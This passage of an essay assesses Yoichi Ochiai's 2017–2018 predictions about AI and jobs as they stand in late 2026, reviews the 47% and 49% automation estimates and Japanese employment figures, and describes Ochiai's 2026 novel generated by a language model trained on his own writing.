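His other writing from 2017 and 2018 does make claims that can be checked. Those in the table come from his February 2017 column, Tanabe's description of *Digital Nature*, and the book with Horie on jobs ten years ahead. The quoted words are from the English version of Dentsu-ho's review of that book. The claims give some idea of how good Ochiai's judgement was at the time, but he may not have repeated any of them in the 2017 book.

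| Claim | Source | Implied date | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are starting to lose the ability to tell a conversation with a program from one with a person | Column, 2017 | Already under way | Borne out for text |
| People will lose the ability to tell virtual things from material ones | Column, 2017 | None | Partly borne out, for pictures and sound |
| AI diagnoses from "tens of thousands of possible scenarios" while doctors treat and operate | Book with Horie, 2018 | About 2028 | Partly borne out |
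| Wheelchairs that detect hazards "may become commonplace" | Book with Horie, 2018 | About 2028 | Too vague to test |
| "Simple manual labor performed by humans will likely disappear almost entirely" (Horie) | Book with Horie, 2018 | When AI gains "hands" | Too vague to test |
| "Humans can easily outperform machines" when nobody has fixed the task | Book with Horie, 2018 | True in 2018 | Partly borne out |
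| Society splits into people whom machines direct and people who use machines to start ventures | *Digital Nature*, 2018 | None | Partly borne out |

Ochiai's claim about conversation has held up best. He was probably exaggerating in early 2017, when most chatbots were recognizable as machines within a few lines, but a chatbot can now keep up a written exchange that many people would take for human. His related claim about virtual and material things has held up less well. Almost anyone can mistake a generated photograph for a real one, but people don't mistake virtual objects for physical ones.

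The book with Horie described roughly the division of labour that now seems possible in medicine. AI is very good at working through possible diagnoses, and people still treat patients and operate. Its exception for rare diseases looks weaker than it did, because current models learn from a great deal of medical writing and do not need thousands of examples of each illness.

Horie's claim about manual labour depends on robots that can handle objects as well as people do, and these were still mostly in trials in late 2026. He thought AI in 2018 could replace only human eyes and ears, and his claim has no deadline. Ueda's longer paper includes an older forecast by the researcher Ichisugi, who wrote in 2014 that general AI would first take over the hard, dirty and dangerous jobs people avoid, along with intellectual work such as programming. AI now writes a great deal of software, but most of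 the dirty jobs still need people.

Ochiai's claim that people easily beat machines at tasks nobody has defined in advance needs the most revision. It was true of AI in 2018, when, as Tomohiro Inoue explains in a 2025 article on AI and unemployment, a shogi program could only play shogi and an image recognizer could only recognize images, so a person had to define every job beforehand. Today's AI agents can take a loosely worded goal and work out the steps themselves. People still usually choose the goal, so a narrower version of Ochiai's claim holds. That version is perhaps less comforting, since a company needs far fewer people to choose goals than to carry them out.

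### What the 47% and 49% estimates measured

When the book came out, Japanese discussion of AI and work centered on estimates that 47% of jobs in the United States and 49% in Japan were at risk of automation. Tanabe traces the debate to the US figure, which comes from a 2013 paper by Michael Osborne and the economist Carl Benedikt Frey.

Frey and Osborne examined 702 American occupations. Working with a group of AI researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could take over 70 of the occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those 70 to estimate a probability for every occupation, using data on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each one needs. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in those occupations. The Nomura Research Institute later applied the method to 601 Japanese occupations to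 reach its 49% figure.

The estimates therefore give the share of workers whose occupations machines could technically take over, within perhaps ten or twenty years. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost. An employer replaces a worker only if the machine is cheaper, legal to use and acceptable to customers. Most occupations also combine many tasks, and a machine that does half of them may leave the worker busier with the rest. The method also did not count new jobs that might be created.

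The distinction was easy to lose in Japanese. In the abstract of his paper, Ueda describes the 49% of workers with the verb *okikaerareru*, which can mean either that AI can replace them or that it does. Later in the paper he uses a phrase that only means "replaceable". Tanabe's account also goes further than the original by saying Osborne predicted that most transport and logistics jobs would disappear.

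Ueda also reads too much into the differences between countries. He gives 35% for Britain and attributes Japan's higher figure to stronger protection for Japanese workers, which he says delayed their replacement. This may be part of the reason, but the figures also depend on what jobs each country has and how its statisticians classify them. The gap of two percentage points between Japan and the United States is too small to support any theory about labour protection.

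Counting from publication, the period runs from 2023 to 2033 for the American estimate and from 2025 to 2035 for the Japanese one, so it is early to judge either. But Frey and Osborne treated originality as an obstacle to automation, which already looks dated because AI can now write and draw to a standard that many customers will pay for. They probably put the risk too low for illustrators and too high for some people who work with their hands.

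### Employment in Japan since then

Employment in Japan rose from about 64 million people in 2015 to almost 68 million in 2024, while unemployment fell from 3.4% to 2.5%, according to the government's Labour Force Survey. Read as a forecast of job losses, the 49% would amount to about 31 million jobs. The economy ministry predicted in 2016 that there would be fewer jobs by fiscal 2030, but so far the number has risen.

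A shrinking population explains why automation and full employment could go together. According to an article in the August–September 2017 issue of *Business Labor Trend*, a magazine from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, labour shortages and technological unemployment would exist side by side. The article gave the example of railway stations, where clerks sold tickets and other staff punched them at the gate until machines took over both jobs. Most of these workers did not become unemployed, because the stations had other work for them and new shops opened inside. But the article warned that technology would now move faster.

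The shortages were large compared with what AI was expected to contribute. Ueda cites a calculation that Japan would be 5.83 million workers short of what it needed in 2025 to keep growing at the same rate. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 0.9% to 1.2%, it would make up for 1.14 million of those workers, or about a fifth. His paper also includes an estimate that Japan would be short 680,000 care workers in 2035. If those figures are right, employers who automated jobs would often be filling vacancies.

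However, total employment can hide a mismatch between workers and jobs. In its outlook for 2018 to 2030, which Tanabe quotes, the Mitsubishi Research Institute forecasts a serious surplus of production and office workers by 2030 and a shortage of 1.7 million specialists. Tanabe concludes that people without specialist knowledge would want work but be unable to get it. A redundant office clerk cannot become a nurse or an engineer in a few weeks, so this forecast could come true even if vacancies stayed high. It is more useful than the 49% forecast, and 2030 is still four years away.

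Inoue thinks the railway ticket clerk is a poor guide to what comes next, because AI becomes more like a person as it improves and the steam engine never did. He is replying to economists who dismissed fears of AI unemployment, usually by pointing out that the steam engine had caused only local and temporary job losses. The ticket clerk could move to a shop because the ticket machine could not work there. But changing jobs no longer helps if a machine can learn the new job as quickly as the displaced worker.

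This is a good argument about what could happen, and employment figures for 2024 don't refute it because they predate the most capable agents. In his slides on the future of work, Inoue adds two warnings from outside Japan. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within five years. Citrini Research, in a 2026 scenario set two years ahead, imagines companies automating most knowledge work so fast that output grows while incomes fall, producing a "ghost GDP" of output that too few people can afford to buy. But both warnings are forecasts, and people in Japan have already heard such forecasts for a decade.

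Low unemployment is weak evidence about whether technology creates or destroys jobs. Ueda treats the fall in American unemployment from 9% in April 2010 to 5% in 2015 as proof that technology had created jobs, although the economy was recovering from a financial crisis. Japan's low rate owes a lot to its ageing population, so it doesn't show that AI has reduced unemployment or that AI has done no harm.

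### Which workers have gained

Figures published in 2024 and 2025 show that many Japanese workers had barely used AI. The communications ministry's 2025 white paper found that 26.7% of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, up from 9.1% a year before, compared with 68.8% in the United States. The February–March 2024 issue of *Works*, a magazine from the recruitment company Recruit, put heavy users of AI at 8% and found that people who were more satisfied with their jobs and careers used AI more.

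The finding doesn't show that a bored employee would become happier by using AI, though Ochiai's readers might take it as encouragement. AI may make work more satisfying by removing the dull parts, but people who already like their jobs and are free to try new tools may also be the first to experiment with it.

The same issue of *Works* supports Ochiai's low opinion of set tasks. One article argues that AI is speeding up technological unemployment by replacing work that people do to instructions. In another, Amazon delivery workers say the number of parcels they handle doubled after an app was introduced, and one complains that AI exists to push people too hard. Their situation is fairly close to that of the lower half of the split society in *Digital Nature*. It differs from the usual picture of automation because the software took over giving orders, while people still do the physical work.

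It is harder to show that independence protects people. Freelancers are a reasonable test, since they choose their projects and find their own customers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied a large online freelance marketplace after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Freelancers in the occupations most exposed to it, such as writing, soon had about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. A record of high-quality work did not protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost more.

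The losses are small and cover only the first months, but they weaken the claim that being good at something and working for oneself is enough. Ochiai could fairly answer that he recommends a subject nobody else cares about, whereas many people in a marketplace offer much the same service. No study of people in such niches turned up, and one would be difficult to do because researchers would have to find the hobbyists who never made any money as well as the ones who did.

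### A novel trained on its author

On 18 September 2026 Ochiai published his first novel, *すべては計算でできている* ("Everything Is Made of Computation"), and says he did not write a single character of its text. Its hero is a 29-year-old systems engineer, the same age as Ochiai when *Survival Strategy* came out. The engineer talks through unfairness at work, jealousy, marriage, his parents and a death with an AI that calls itself Negi, after a rank of Shinto priest. The novel treats people as computing devices with a brain and a body.

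Real Sound's interview *1文字も書いていない？* ("Not a Single Character Written?", 2026) explains how he made it. He began with an existing large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, and built the tools, rules and repeated steps it would follow to draft a novel. The results disappointed him because the narration was flat and had little literary novelty. This mattered because he thinks a novel, like music or a haiku, can succeed on the feel of its words even where they mean very little.

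So he also trained the model on his own language, starting in February. He collected about 350 million characters, which he reckons would fill some 4,000 paperbacks. About 20 million came from his public posts on X and 25 million from those on the blogging site note, together about an eighth of the total. Transcripts of interviews and conversations added about 30 million. The hardest material to gather was personal, including files from the Mac he used as a student, old social-media diaries, emails and chat messages.

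Early versions of his model produced the usual bad AI prose. The writing improved suddenly in about July, which he attributes to the private writing and the speech. His roughly 250 academic papers contributed no individuality, because papers follow a fixed form. He says that people who have written dozens of books often assume the books would be enough to train an AI in their style, but that the result is only parody.

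The finding is plausible, but he did not test it very strictly. He was rebuilding the surrounding tools to suit the new model at the same time, and he himself judged whether the prose sounded like him. A fairer test would give readers unlabelled passages from the novel, from his own essays and from a model trained only on his published books. An interview in the 2024 issue of *Works* includes a complaint that debates about AI neglect the audience's feelings, and the question of what people want from a novel. So far, Ochiai has mostly answered by describing what he wanted from the novel.

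While editing, Ochiai changed no words and gave no direct instructions to correct a particular passage, because human corrections would have made the title untrue. AI also wrote the afterword and made the cover. But an editor had asked him for a novel, and he chose the training data, designed the procedure and decided in July that the prose had become good. The experiment fits his older view that people supply the wish to do something and machines can do the rest.

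Ochiai concludes, in a line Real Sound uses as its headline, that individuality does not come out unless a life has some flavour to it. This is an appealing defence of the advice to follow one's interests, because an AI trained on a dull life would presumably write dull prose. But it also undermines the promise of "irreplaceable value". If 350 million characters are enough to reproduce a person's way of writing, then a machine can learn individuality, and Ochiai is protected because nobody else has his old emails, a protection that employees lack if their company stores every message and meeting.
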